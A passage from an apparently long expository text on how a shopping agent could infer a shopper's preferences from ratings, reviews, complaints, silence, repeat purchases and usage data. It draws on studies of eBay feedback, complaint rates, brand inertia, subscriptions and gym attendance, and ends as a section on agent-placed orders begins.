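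Bohren and colleagues tested this problem with 2,279 people in small markets where the products were two quizzes about celebrities and fictional characters. Each person got £2.50 and could spend £1.70 to take one of the quizzes, which paid £0.45 per correct answer, or do a dull counting task for free. In some markets, one quiz was easier for everyone. In others, one quiz suited people over 50 and the other suited people under 30. In trial runs, older people earned about £4.00 on their own generation's quiz and £2.38 on the other, and younger people earned similar amounts on their own generation's quiz and the other.

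In each market with ratings, thirty people entered one after another and saw the average rating from those before them. Where everyone found the same quiz easier, the ratings raised the earnings of the last fifteen people by about £0.43 each, compared with people who saw no ratings. Where tastes differed between younger and older people, the ratings did not clearly change earnings overall, but shifted them between the two groups. If the early ratings happened to favour the younger people's quiz, younger people earned more and older people earned less.

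The individual ratings were sound. Nearly everyone left one, nobody was paid to rate a quiz highly, and their ratings closely followed what they had earned. The averages failed because they combined ratings from people who wanted different things. Hiding the ratings until a quiz had five of them didn't raise earnings, but showing people only the ratings from their own age group did, as did replacing the ratings with a recommendation based on how similar people had performed.

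Real shoppers have photographs and descriptions as well as ratings, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much ratings matter. It also left out people between 30 and 50, which made the two groups unusually easy to separate. An agent would seldom know in advance which difference between buyers matters; age, for example, might predict taste in celebrities but not in headphones.

The agent could look for reviewers who have rated other products as Ruth did, or who describe themselves in a relevant way, as the Korean shop's reviewers can by adding their height, weight and usual size. But narrowing the group leaves fewer reviews. If a jacket has forty reviews and one reviewer in ten is built like Ruth, the agent has only four to use, and one bad zip could change the result. A reasonable compromise is to start from the overall average and move towards the similar reviewers' average as their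 number grows. For faults such as a broken zip, the agent should use all forty reviews, since a zip breaks regardless of the wearer's size.

In its summary of the study by Schoenmueller and colleagues, Columbia Business School recommends giving more weight to people who review many products, because they are less selective about what they review. That makes sense for judging general quality, but an occasional reviewer who resembles Ruth may be more useful for judging fit than a prolific one who doesn't.

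### Price and expectations in a rating

People rate a product partly against what they paid and what they expected. Hui and colleagues cite a study by Luca and Reshef (2021) in which price increases led to lower average ratings. Bohren and colleagues cite another in which people who had paid more tended to leave lower ratings because they had expected more. But at the California winery a high price counted against only the weaker wine, so an agent can't adjust all ratings for price in the same way.

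An agent can at least avoid comparing ratings across very different prices. A $30 pair of headphones with 4.5 stars may be worse than a $140 pair with 4.3, because many buyers of the cheaper pair meant "good for $30". If Ruth has $140 to spend, those ratings don't show which pair she would prefer. Price changes can also affect a single product's rating. If a maker launches a product at $80 and later raises the price to $140, the average still includes ratings from people who thought they had found a bargain. An agent with review dates and a price history could separate the two periods.

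The same applies to Ruth's own ratings. She might give a cheap umbrella four stars and a more expensive one three, but still prefer the more expensive one.

### What the text adds

Three people might each give the headphones three stars for different reasons, and their ratings would count the same in the average. One writes that the headphones arrived late, another that they pinch when she wears glasses, and the third that the battery lasts twelve hours instead of the promised thirty. The first review is about the delivery, the second matters only to some buyers, and the third matters to anyone who believed the listing.

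Much of the benefit in the Korean study probably also came from the text of the reviews. When nine reviews in ten give five stars, a shopper learns very little from another five-star rating, but a comment that a shirt runs small can stop her ordering the wrong size. The comments needn't be long, as they averaged about 46 characters. The study didn't separate the effects of text and stars, so the text's contribution remains an inference.

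A language model can turn such comments into records an agent can compare. From "great sound, but they hurt after an hour with my glasses on", it could record that the sound was good and that the headphones became uncomfortable after an hour when worn with glasses. The agent would then check those conditions against what it knows about Ruth. She wears her headphones for about forty minutes at a time, so the complaint matters less for her than for someone who wears them all day.

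Working out what Ruth values from her own reviews is harder, even if the model reads every sentence correctly, because people write about what surprised them. If seven of her ten reviews mention slow delivery and one mentions comfort, she may still care much more about comfort but usually have no complaints about it. Counting topics would then rank her priorities in the wrong order. How her overall rating changes with each feature is a better guide. If she still gives five stars when the parcel is late but never when something is uncomfortable, comfort matters more to her than fast delivery.

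Given the jam experiment, the agent should also trust a report of an event, such as "I stopped wearing them after a month", more than a reviewer's stated reason for choosing the product. It should discount praise that repeats the wording of the product page.

Reading a review accurately is therefore different from understanding the reviewer. People can check the model's reading by going through the same reviews and comparing their notes with its own. Checking whether the agent understands Ruth requires it to predict something she hasn't told it yet, such as which of two unfamiliar pairs she would rather keep after trying both. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second, especially if it fills gaps in her few reviews with what shoppers generally want.

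## Complaints, messages and silence

Ruth never complained about her headphones, although they pinched and the battery eventually faded. Most disappointing purchases leave no public sign that something went wrong. A marketplace can still learn from silence by comparing how many of each seller's customers say nothing. A single shopper's silence is much harder to interpret, because she may have had many reasons not to write.

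### How much goes unsaid

Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, examined more than 44 million sales on eBay's US site in October 2011. Only 0.39% drew negative feedback, but buyers opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, so at least six in ten disputed sales had no negative feedback. Opening a dispute takes much more effort than leaving negative feedback. More than 3.3% of the private messages buyers sent to sellers after a sale contained language suggesting a bad experience.

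One reason for the gap is that feedback on eBay isn't anonymous. Until 2008, a seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return. eBay then stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively, but some sellers found other ways to retaliate. Nosko and Tadelis cite news reports of a seller who threatened a buyer by phone and another who sued over a negative comment. A buyer with a mediocre experience can avoid this risk by saying nothing.

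The public scores are therefore even more bunched at the top than the star ratings at the Korean clothing shop. The median seller had 100% positive feedback. A seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth, though a newcomer to the site would probably have thought that score was excellent.

### Counting silence against the seller

If unhappy buyers tend to say nothing, a seller with many silent buyers is probably worse than one with few. eBay's public feedback percentage leaves silent buyers out because it divides positive ratings by the number of sales with feedback. Nosko and Tadelis divided positive ratings by all sales instead and called the result "effective percent positive".

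| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 150 |
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Sales without feedback | 20 | 50 |
| Public percentage | 99% | 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 82.5% | 66% |

The two sellers looked identical to a shopper because eBay didn't show how many sales each had made. Across all the sellers in the data, the median effective percentage was 67%, and effective percentages varied far more than the public scores. Buyers were less likely to open a dispute or leave bad ratings after buying from a seller with a higher effective percentage, which supports the idea that buyers who leave no feedback have often had a bad experience.

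In a stronger test, the hidden score predicted whether buyers would return to eBay. The researchers followed 935,326 buyers until May 2014, a 10% sample of people who opened a US account in 2011 and bought something within 30 days. Buyers were about 4 percentage points more likely to buy on eBay again within 180 days after a purchase from a seller in the top quarter by effective percentage than after one from a seller in the bottom quarter. This comparison adjusts for price, type of product, the buyer's experience and the seller's public reputation.

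The seller's score mattered most for buyers who were new to the site. After a buyer's third purchase, a score 10 points higher went with a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of buying again. After more than a thousand purchases, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. Nosko and Tadelis explain this as learning. One bad purchase can change a newcomer's opinion of eBay more than that of a regular customer, who has hundreds of others to judge the site by.

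The link was weaker for whether the buyer returned to the same seller, with a gap of about 2 points between the top and bottom quarters. People seem to partly blame the whole marketplace for a bad purchase. If Ruth stops using a marketplace, an agent shouldn't conclude that she dislikes everything she bought there, since a single careless seller may have driven her away.

### The ranking experiment

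Buyers couldn't see the effective percentage, but they might have noticed something that went with it, such as a careful description. To rule this out, the researchers persuaded eBay to give sellers with higher effective percentages better positions in search results for 10% of US traffic from 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012. The analysis covered 1.26 million people who saw the new ranking and 11.49 million who saw the usual one.

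In the group with the new ranking, 61.85% later bought on eBay again, compared with 61.55% in the other group. These percentages include everyone who searched, whether or not they bought anything during the experiment. The group with the new ranking happened to contain slightly keener shoppers. When the researchers allowed for how much people had bought and searched, the gap shrank from 0.3 percentage points to about 0.1, but it was still statistically significant.

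The effect was only a tenth of a percentage point, but it came from a small change in seller quality. The average effective percentage of the sellers people bought from rose only from 61.57% to 62.27%. Dividing the adjusted effect by that increase gives about 0.16 points of extra repeat buying for each point of seller quality, close to the 0.14 found among the new buyers. The unadjusted gap would give 0.43, so the agreement depends on the adjustment. Still, both methods found more repeat buying with higher seller quality, and the experiment had the advantage of random assignment.

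With the new ranking, people were also just as likely to buy something after a search, although they bought from somewhat different sellers. A marketplace that judged rankings only by same-day sales would have had no reason to prefer the new one.

Nosko and Tadelis advise against showing the new score to shoppers. If eBay published it, sellers would most likely harass buyers who hadn't left feedback, because each missing rating would lower the seller's score. The extra ratings would reflect how persistent a seller was, and silence would lose much of its value as evidence. The score works only while sellers have no reason to influence it, and any shopping agent that became known for penalising silence would face the same problem.

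### When a platform fills the silence

eBay has since begun to count many silent sales as successes. Under the policy in eBay's *Updates to Feedback*, a UK seller automatically gets a positive rating seven days after delivery if the parcel was tracked and on time and the buyer has neither left feedback nor reported a problem. The rating counts towards the seller's public percentage. If the buyer later leaves feedback, it replaces the automatic rating.

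eBay began adding automatic ratings in the UK in late April 2025, in the US that September and in Australia in March 2026. Its *Get recognised for great service* tells Australian sellers that buyers aren't notified when eBay adds a rating for them. Nosko and Tadelis put the share of buyers who leave feedback at about 65%, but cllct's *eBay aims to boost seller trust with Automated Feedback feature* quotes eBay as saying that only about one in three do. If eBay's figure is right, automatic ratings could soon outnumber those buyers leave themselves.

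The policy reverses the order of the two sellers above if all their silent sales qualify, because more of seller B's customers said nothing. Seller A then has 119 positive ratings out of 120, or 99.2%, and seller B has 149 out of 150, or 99.3%.

On-time delivery is useful to know about, but it doesn't show that the buyer liked the product. The UK ratings include a standard comment that the order was tracked and on time, so an agent that reads the comments can distinguish these ratings from real praise. An agent that uses only the percentage will unknowingly count buyers who said nothing as satisfied.

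### Messages to the seller

Many buyers who leave no public complaint write to the seller instead. Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis (2015), in *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, studied 773,283 eBay purchases from June 2011 and checked whether the buyer had sent a message after paying. They sorted the messages using a list of negative terms, such as "annoyed", "damaged" and "negative feedback". They counted a purchase as a reported bad experience if the buyer said the item hadn't arrived or wasn't as described, tried to reverse the payment, or left a poor rating.

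The table's last column is the likelihood ratio calculated from the first two. "Went well" means that the buyer reported no bad experience.

| Messages after payment | Share of purchases | Reported a bad experience | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 4% | 1.8 |
| Neutral only | About 7.5% | 13% | 0.5 |
| At least one negative | About 7.5% | Over a third | 0.15 |

Even a neutral message is a mildly bad sign, because someone whose purchase went well has little need to contact the seller, and the word list was crude enough to miss some complaints. A negative message is much stronger evidence, though most buyers who sent one reported no bad experience in any other way. Some may have got what they wanted by writing. According to the study, buyers can threaten to leave a bad review to get a problem fixed, and then not post one.

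These figures also imply that about half of the buyers who reported a bad experience hadn't written to the seller. The true share of unhappy buyers who send no message must be higher, because anyone who was disappointed and told nobody counts as having had a good experience. The sample overstates how common problems are, since the researchers picked a bad purchase whenever a buyer had one.

Masterov and colleagues then scored each seller by the share of the past year's sales that led to a negative message. About 8% of buyers bought nothing more on eBay in the following year. Buying from a seller whose score was one standard deviation worse than average raised that figure by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a tenth. The effective percentage had an effect of the same size, and the two scores weren't closely correlated, so a marketplace gains by using both.

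Both scores mostly measure how well a seller describes, packs and sends things. They are useful for deciding where Ruth should buy her headphones, but much less useful for predicting which headphones she would like.

### Complaints made in conversation

Language models can read such messages far better than a word list can, but politeness still makes dissatisfaction harder to detect. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer of an online fundraising platform who wrote civilly about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the support agent and then rated the conversation 1 out of 5. The study covers 70,450 of the platform's support conversations, of which customers rated only 5.55%. Potteiger had GPT-5.4 judge each customer's tone and satisfaction separately.

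The satisfaction estimate matched the ratings better than tone did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.36). When it flagged a customer as unhappy, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 29% for tone. But it found only 31% of the conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower, hardly more than tone did. The study comes from Dimension Labs, whose platform did the labelling, so the company had an interest in a good result.

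A shopper may also be dissatisfied with the agent itself. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's next message shows that ChatGPT's last answer was unsatisfactory, using 107 conversations in which users had marked the answers they didn't like. On a measure where guessing would score 17.8%, the best methods scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone. Some unhappy users' messages contained little sign of dissatisfaction. For example, one user who had asked for a short profile text for a watch shop replied only "shorter".

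Some methods did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, which suggests that a change in how someone writes can be informative. If Ruth usually writes full sentences but answers a recommendation with "fine", an agent might ask whether something is wrong. The study included so few conversations that it only gives a reason to try this.

A shopper can give a customer service chat a low rating even though it solved her problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that customers gave lower ratings when staff chose to take over a chat from an AI system than when staff handled the whole chat, but were no more likely to have to try again. The study attributes the lower ratings to differences in style. Neither the rating nor the fact that the problem was solved is strong evidence about the product.

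People now also use AI to write complaints. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in US financial complaints by August 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). If a chatbot turns "they won't give me my money back" into three firm paragraphs, an agent can no longer judge how upset a shopper is by how forcefully she writes. It would do better to use the facts she reports and what she asks for.

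Chatbots may also bring in complaints from people who would otherwise have given up. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes one for Indian consumers, many of whom struggle with legal language, time limits and working out which body is responsible. Making it easier to complain can increase complaints about a product that hasn't changed, so an agent shouldn't directly compare this year's count with one from before such tools existed.

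### Who complains

To find out who stays silent, a researcher needs a list of people who had a problem, including those who never mentioned it. Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, found such lists in nine legal cases against companies accused of defrauding their customers. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) compares the companies' customer records with complaints to government agencies and the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that handle consumer disputes.

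In the five cases where people typically lost between $30 and $110, there were 0.35 to 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the three cases with typical losses above about $1,600, there were 28 to 144. People complain to the company itself much more often than to outside bodies, so these figures understate how often they complain at all. But they show how rarely an outside observer would hear about an ordinary purchase that went wrong.

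Complaint rates also varied by area. After adjusting for income, education, age and other differences between areas, complaints per victim were 61% lower in an area where all residents were black than in one where none were. The equivalent gap for Hispanic residents was 43%.

People in these areas may have been less likely to realise they had been cheated or to know where to complain. That should matter less to someone who has lost thousands of dollars, yet the gap remained in the cases with large losses. Distrust of government doesn't explain the gap well either, because complaints to the private bureaus followed a similar pattern. Raval finds limited support for a broader lack of trust in other people and institutions as an explanation. In a national survey, 39% of white respondents said most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.

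Complaints per resident show a different pattern. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, analysed 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018 and found higher rates in heavily black areas than elsewhere. The two results are compatible if people in those areas are victims much more often, which is what Raval concludes. A complaint rate depends on both how often things go wrong and how often people then complain, so the rate alone can't separate the two.

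The same paper sets out the steps between a harm and an official complaint. The victim has to realise that something is wrong, find out what can be done, usually try the company first, and then decide that going further is worth the time. Some people never realise that something is wrong. Someone who takes a useless herbal supplement may feel better for other reasons and credit the pills. She is then satisfied and doesn't complain, but her silence isn't evidence that the pills worked.

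### What unequal complaining does to an agent

Suppose two models of kettle each sell 1,000 units. The first leaks for 100 buyers, and 20 of them complain. The second leaks for 200 buyers, but only 16 complain because they live in places where people complain 60% less often. An agent that favors the kettle with fewer complaints will recommend the second, which is twice as likely to leak. It will also do nothing about a fault that affects only people who seldom complain, such as one caused by the hard water in their area.

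Raval suggests giving more weight to complaints from places that complain less. Complaints from mostly black areas would need about twice the weight of those from a typical area to reflect the number of victims. In the kettle example, the right weight for the second group is 2.5, which turns 16 complaints into 40 and shows that the second kettle is worse. But an agent needs an independent record of who had a problem to calculate these weights, and weighting can't help if nobody complains.

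The figures also describe areas, so an agent that used Ruth's postcode to interpret her silence would be guessing about her from her neighbours. It could look at her own behaviour instead. Delivery tracking, for instance, shows which of her parcels arrived late, whether or not she mentioned it. If eight parcels came several days late and she complained about none of them, her silence about other problems is probably weak evidence that all is well. This is only a rough guide, because she may be more willing to complain about a broken kettle than a late one.

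Without a check like this, an agent could serve quiet shoppers worse than those who complain. If one customer complains about every disappointing purchase and another never does, the agent will keep improving its choices for the first but leave them unchanged for the second.

### One silent shopper and many

Suppose Ruth complains about 10% of the purchases that go badly and 1% of those that go well. Her silence is then almost no evidence that a purchase went well. Keeping an item is similarly weak evidence when returns are difficult. The agent should leave its estimate almost unchanged and look for better evidence, such as whether she uses the item.

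Her silence means more when it is unusual for her. If she normally reviews everything she buys for the kitchen and says nothing about a new pan, the agent has some reason to wonder about the pan. It has no such reason with the headphones, because she ignores most requests for reviews.

Across many buyers, the share who leave a positive rating can indicate how many were satisfied. Suppose satisfied buyers leave one 85% of the time and dissatisfied buyers 10% of the time, perhaps out of politeness. Seller A's score of 82.5% would then mean that about 97% of its buyers were satisfied, and seller B's 66% would mean about 75%. But if seller B's satisfied customers leave positive ratings only 68% of the time, because they are older or buy in a hurry, about 97% of its buyers were satisfied too. An agent should therefore compare silence only between sellers with similar goods and similar customers,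 and check the comparison against disputes or returns where it can.

It also needs the number of sales, which marketplaces often don't disclose. An independent agent with many users could count what happened after its own purchases, but the unhappiest users may stop using it without saying why. If 1,000 people try the agent and 200 leave after a bad purchase, a survey of the remaining 800 could find nearly all of them satisfied. The agent would have to keep counting the last orders of users who left, as Nosko and Tadelis did when they treated a buyer's failure to come back as an outcome.

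The agent can ask Ruth directly. Asking after every purchase would annoy her, and the agent doesn't need to ask about a $4 sponge. The question is worth her time when her answer would change what the agent does, for instance just before it orders another pair of the same headphones.

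## Repeat purchases, their decay and actual use

By the time Ruth orders a second bag of the same coffee, she has drunk the first. Whatever persuaded her to buy the first bag, her second order should depend more on what she thought of the coffee, and less on the product page, than her first order did.

Suppose 50% of the people the coffee suits buy it again, and 10% of those it doesn't suit. A second order then has a likelihood ratio of 5, compared with 1.4 for keeping an item in the earlier returns example. Not reordering has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which is only mild evidence that the coffee doesn't suit the shopper.

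But people also buy things again out of inertia, because it is a habit, the default or less effort, and not because they prefer the product. Suppose 30% of buyers in both groups press "buy again" without thinking, and the rest behave as before. The shares who reorder rise from 50% and 10% to 65% and 37%, and the ratio between them drops from 5 to about 1.8. A repeat purchase is therefore much weaker evidence of preference when inertia is common.

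For many products, the lack of a second order means nothing. People rarely buy a novel twice, however much they loved it. Ruth replaced her headphones with another brand, which counts slightly against the first pair, but the maker may have discontinued that model. Coming back to a marketplace is even weaker evidence about any one product, since eBay's buyers seemed to react largely to how sellers treated them.

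### Taste or habit

People who bought a brand last time are more likely to buy it this time, but that doesn't prove the last purchase had any effect. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, set out the problem for employment, where people who have worked before are more likely to work again. Having a job may make someone more employable or keener to work, which Heckman calls true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that researchers can't observe, so past work only indicates who was likely to work anyway. He calls this spurious state dependence.

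Heckman explains the difference with urns. Each person draws a ball from their own urn, and a red ball means that the event happens. In one version, the urns contain different shares of red balls, and those shares stay fixed. Past draws help an observer guess what is in someone's urn but don't affect the next draw. In another version, all the urns start out the same, and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn, which makes another red draw more likely.

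Suppose half of all coffee shoppers choose brand A 90% of the time, the other half choose it 10% of the time, and past purchases don't affect what anyone buys next. Among people who bought A last time, 82% will buy it next, compared with 18% of those who bought something else. An agent that pooled these shoppers' data might conclude that buying A once makes people much more likely to buy it again, even though the shoppers differ only in taste.

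"Spurious" dependence is the useful kind for a shopping agent because it comes from the lasting tastes the agent is looking for. The agent can check which kind it has by looking within one person's history. If Ruth buys A about 90% of the time whatever she bought last, habit isn't driving her choice. But this check needs a long history, and the agent may fill the gaps with other people's records. Heckman warns that pooling people without allowing for their different starting points exaggerates the effect of the past. In his data on married women, past employment still had an effect for those beyond the childbearing years after he allowed for these differences, but cruder methods greatly overstated it.

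In another of his urn models, someone swaps a random portion of the balls after every draw, whatever the result, so old draws gradually become less informative. Tastes can drift in the same way, which is a reason to give Ruth's orders from five years ago less weight than last month's.

### Discounts and hurricanes

Groceries are a good place to look for inertia because households buy them often. Researchers commonly test for it with temporary discounts. If a household switches brands because of a price cut and keeps buying the new brand at full price, the first purchase may itself have made later ones more likely. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) used a very flexible model of how tastes vary between households, to avoid mistaking lasting differences in taste for inertia. They still found inertia, and passing changes in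 taste didn't explain it.

Dubé and colleagues then compared three explanations. A past purchase might create a form of loyalty, save the shopper from searching again, or teach her about the product. Their data fitted loyalty but not search or learning. This fits poorly with the idea that a second purchase is better evidence of what a shopper values because she has learned something. The data probably didn't fit learning because shoppers already know most ordinary groceries, so one more purchase teaches them little. Learning probably matters more when Ruth tries an unfamiliar coffee.

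*Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) challenged the finding of inertia itself. Before a hurricane, a rush to buy bottled water leaves shops running low, and many households buy a different brand from usual. If one purchase creates inertia, some of these households should keep buying the substitute once their usual brand is back in stock.

Levine and Seiler looked for US counties where sales of emergency supplies jumped as one of fourteen hurricanes approached, and followed 15,838 cases in which a household was affected, for about six months before and after. Normally, about two-thirds of the brands a household bought were ones it had bought the time before. That share fell around the hurricane, then immediately returned to its earlier path. They found no sign of inertia. When they applied the usual model to ordinary purchases of bottled water, they did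 find inertia, but too much to be compatible with what happened after the hurricanes.

They suggest that discounts may be part of the problem, because a discounted brand may also get advertising or a better shelf position that can outlast the discount. Buyers who seem loyal would then still be responding to the seller's marketing. An agent could likewise mistake repeat purchases for loyalty when a product's maker keeps paying for the top slot.

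The hurricane study covers one kind of product, and the researchers inferred the shortages from sales. It also tests only whether a single purchase affects the next. A household that has bought the same water for ten years might go back to it out of a much older habit. Longer interruptions may have more effect. Levine and Seiler cite Figueroa and colleagues' (2021) study of an earthquake in Chile that kept two leading beer brands off the shelves for several weeks. Those brands had lower market shares afterwards.

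An agent usually can't see the start of a shopper's history either. If Ruth connects her accounts today, the earliest order in them may be her tenth bag of the same coffee. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) found in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that common ways of handling this missing history can make estimates of inertia wrong by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

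### Reading repeat-purchase decay

Repeat-purchase decay is the fall over time in the chance that a buyer orders a product again. Some decay is normal, since people move house, change their diets or get bored. The useful comparison is between people who found a product unaided and those who bought it because of a promotion or paid slot, especially after the promotion or slot has ended.

Suppose a bag of coffee lasts one month. Some buyers found it on their own, while others bought it when it was in the top slot, which the maker stopped paying for after month 1. The table shows the share of each group that orders the coffee again in each later month.

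| Months after first order | Found it unaided | Bought it from the paid slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slot still paid for) | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 45% | 18% |
| 4 | 42% | 15% |
| 5 | 40% | 14% |

In month 1, the two groups look almost equally satisfied. When the slot ends, repeat orders fall by about half among buyers who came through it and by a sixth among the others. By month 5, both rates are almost flat, but the slot's buyers reorder at only about a third of the others' rate. If Ruth came through the slot, her reorder in month 1 is weak evidence that she likes the coffee, and her order in month 5 is much better evidence.

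Steering explains only part of the gap between the groups, because people who looked for the coffee by name were probably keener from the start. A rival may also have bought the top slot in month 2 and steered some buyers away, in which case the fall makes the coffee look worse than it is. When a discount ends, the fall partly reflects the price, because someone who buys the coffee at $9 but not at $14 may like it but think $14 is too much.

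Monthly rates are also misleading for products that last longer. Suppose a bottle of detergent lasts three months, and in an average month 25% of its buyers order another, compared with 60% for the coffee. The detergent buyers need a new bottle only one month in three, so they choose the same detergent about 75% of the times they run out.

The agent should therefore measure a gap in orders from when a shopper's supply is likely to run out, given how fast they usually use it. If a half-price offer led Ruth to buy three bags of coffee at once, two months without an order doesn't mean she has stopped liking it. If a bag usually lasts her six weeks, the agent shouldn't treat the fifth week as a lapse.

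A flat repeat-purchase curve doesn't show whether people buy from taste or habit, because both keep them buying. Interruptions are more informative. If Ruth's usual coffee goes out of stock, she has to choose another, and when her usual one returns, she has to choose again. If she goes back to her usual coffee even though the substitute is now easier to reorder, she probably prefers the usual one.

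### Subscriptions and replaced cards

A subscriber can keep paying for years without making another decision. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, show how much this matters by looking at what happens when a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card. Subscribers usually have to give the new details to each service, so a subscription that would normally continue if they did nothing ends that month instead.

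The researchers used records from a large US card network for ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. In an ordinary month, the share of a service's original subscribers who were still paying fell by 2 percentage points on average. Around a card replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. Spending on groceries and petrol through the same accounts recovered completely, which suggests that people had not moved their spending to another card.

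In one of their models, subscribers cancel a service they no longer value only if they think about it that month. The estimated chance that they think about it averaged 18% and ranged from about 4% to 50% between services. At the average, someone who no longer wants the service still has an 82% chance of paying for another month. If everyone who does want it keeps paying, one renewal has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2. Six renewals in a row have a combined ratio of about 3.3, assuming that the chance of thinking about the service is independent from month to month. For the service where that chance was lowest, the combined ratio is only 1.3. An agent would learn more from seeing Ruth enter a new card number once than from six months of payments.

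Inattention raised subscription services' revenue from a given group of subscribers by an estimated 87% on average, and by 230% for the most affected service. If that service's subscribers had paid full attention, their subscriptions would have lasted an average of 3.9 months instead of 14.2.

A model in which subscribers always pay attention but find it a nuisance to cancel or enter a new card fits the same data about as well. Under that model, the average increase in revenue is 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger factor, but they can't confirm this from their data. Some services also make cancelling difficult on purpose, which has led to legal cases.

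The choice of model affects how an agent should interpret a subscription that ends when a card is replaced. If the cause is inattention, Ruth had already stopped wanting the service and only then noticed she was still paying for it. If the cause is nuisance, she may have liked it slightly, but not enough to enter her new card details. The agent also shouldn't assume that she has left for good, because about 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months that the researchers tracked.

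Some people anticipate their own inertia. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023) with a European newspaper, in which fewer people signed up if the subscription would renew automatically. Those who signed up anyway may have been sure they wanted the paper, or too confident that they would remember to cancel.

### Paying and not going

Records of use can show that a continuing payment is no longer good evidence of what a shopper values. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied payment and attendance records for 7,752 members of three US health clubs, where staff swiped a card at each visit. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. Eighty percent of them would have saved money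 by paying per visit.

The researchers would have concluded from the contracts alone that these members went at least twice a week. The members also overestimated their own attendance. When asked how often they would go, people predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual attendance averaged 4.17. Members who cancelled did so, on average, after more than two full months without a visit. An agent with the door records would have known they had stopped going well before an agent with only the card statement.

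Members who stay away may still value exercise and sincerely want to do more of it. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control or efficiency. A member's visits are better evidence of which contract suits her than of how much she cares about fitness. If she goes four times a month, the agent could suggest the pass without taking a view on whether she should go more often.

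Someone who buys twelve computer games in a sale and opens three has shown that she likes a bargain, and perhaps that she overestimates her free time. We learn little about what she thinks of the nine she never opened. If she played one for twenty minutes and never opened it again, that is real evidence that she doesn't value it.

Ruth's use of her headphones is easier to interpret. Every morning for fourteen months she chose to take them on her commute, away from the marketplace page that had ranked her options and steered her. This would be stronger evidence that she values them if she also owned another pair and kept picking these. If she had no other pair, it may show only that she prefers headphones that pinch to a noisy train.

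Makers can still influence use, for example with notifications or rewards for using a product every day. Use can also drop for reasons unrelated to the product. If Ruth started working from home, her listening hours would fall even if she loved the headphones.

### When use and value come apart

People buy smoke alarms, first-aid kits, spare tyres and torches for power cuts hoping never to need them. An agent that ranked Ruth's possessions by hours of use would put her smoke alarm last and might decide not to replace it. For such products, the agent should look at whether she keeps them in working order, or ask whether she would want a replacement if one broke.

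Heavy use can mislead in the opposite direction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

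Their model, built for online media, treats a person as having two selves. An impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals. A more thoughtful one would stop after getting enough, but gets to decide only when the impulse is absent. If someone wants *n* items on average and then takes another *m* on impulse, and each wanted item is worth *v* while any item costs *w* in time, then

length of session = *n* + *m*

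net value = (*v* − *w*)*n* − *wm*

Suppose Ruth watches ten clips at a time on each of two video apps, with *v* = 3 and *w* = 1. On one app she wants all ten, so a session is worth 20. On the other she has had enough after five and watches the next five on impulse, so a session is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Her viewing time is the same on both, so an agent that saw only session length couldn't tell which app served her better.

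If the second app were harder to leave, so that she watched ten extra clips instead of five, her sessions would grow to fifteen clips and be worth nothing to her. If it were any harder to leave, she would stop opening it. So in this model, use can peak just before someone quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones, though some people would say that their impulses are theirs too. In the model, the thoughtful self decides whether to start a session, which suggests that an agent should pay more attention to whether Ruth opens an app than to how long she stays. The agent could also ask her about the chips when there is no bowl in front of her.

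Gym members go to the gym less than they say they want to, while the guest eats more chips than they say they want. In both cases, what people do in the moment differs from what they would choose in advance, so use alone, whether high or low, is not enough to establish what they value.

### The privacy cost of use data

Use data records ordinary life, so it can expose far more than whether a product suits its owner. The times Ruth wears her headphones show when she leaves for work and when she is ill. A connected light or kettle could show when her flat is empty. These devices also record guests and family members, who never agreed to let an agent use their data to learn Ruth's tastes.

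Most shopping decisions need much less detail. To decide whether to replace the headphones with the same model, the agent needs to know roughly how often she wore them and whether that changed. The companion app could calculate on her phone that she wore them on 18 of the last 30 days, and share that figure without the times or places. When a toaster breaks, the agent could ask her about it. Tracking every use of the toaster would intrude on her privacy, and the agent would learn almost nothing about which one to buy next.

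### When the agent places the order

Suppose Ruth chooses a brand of coffee and asks her agent to keep her supplied. The agent reorders it every month, so after half a year her history contains six purchases that came from one decision.

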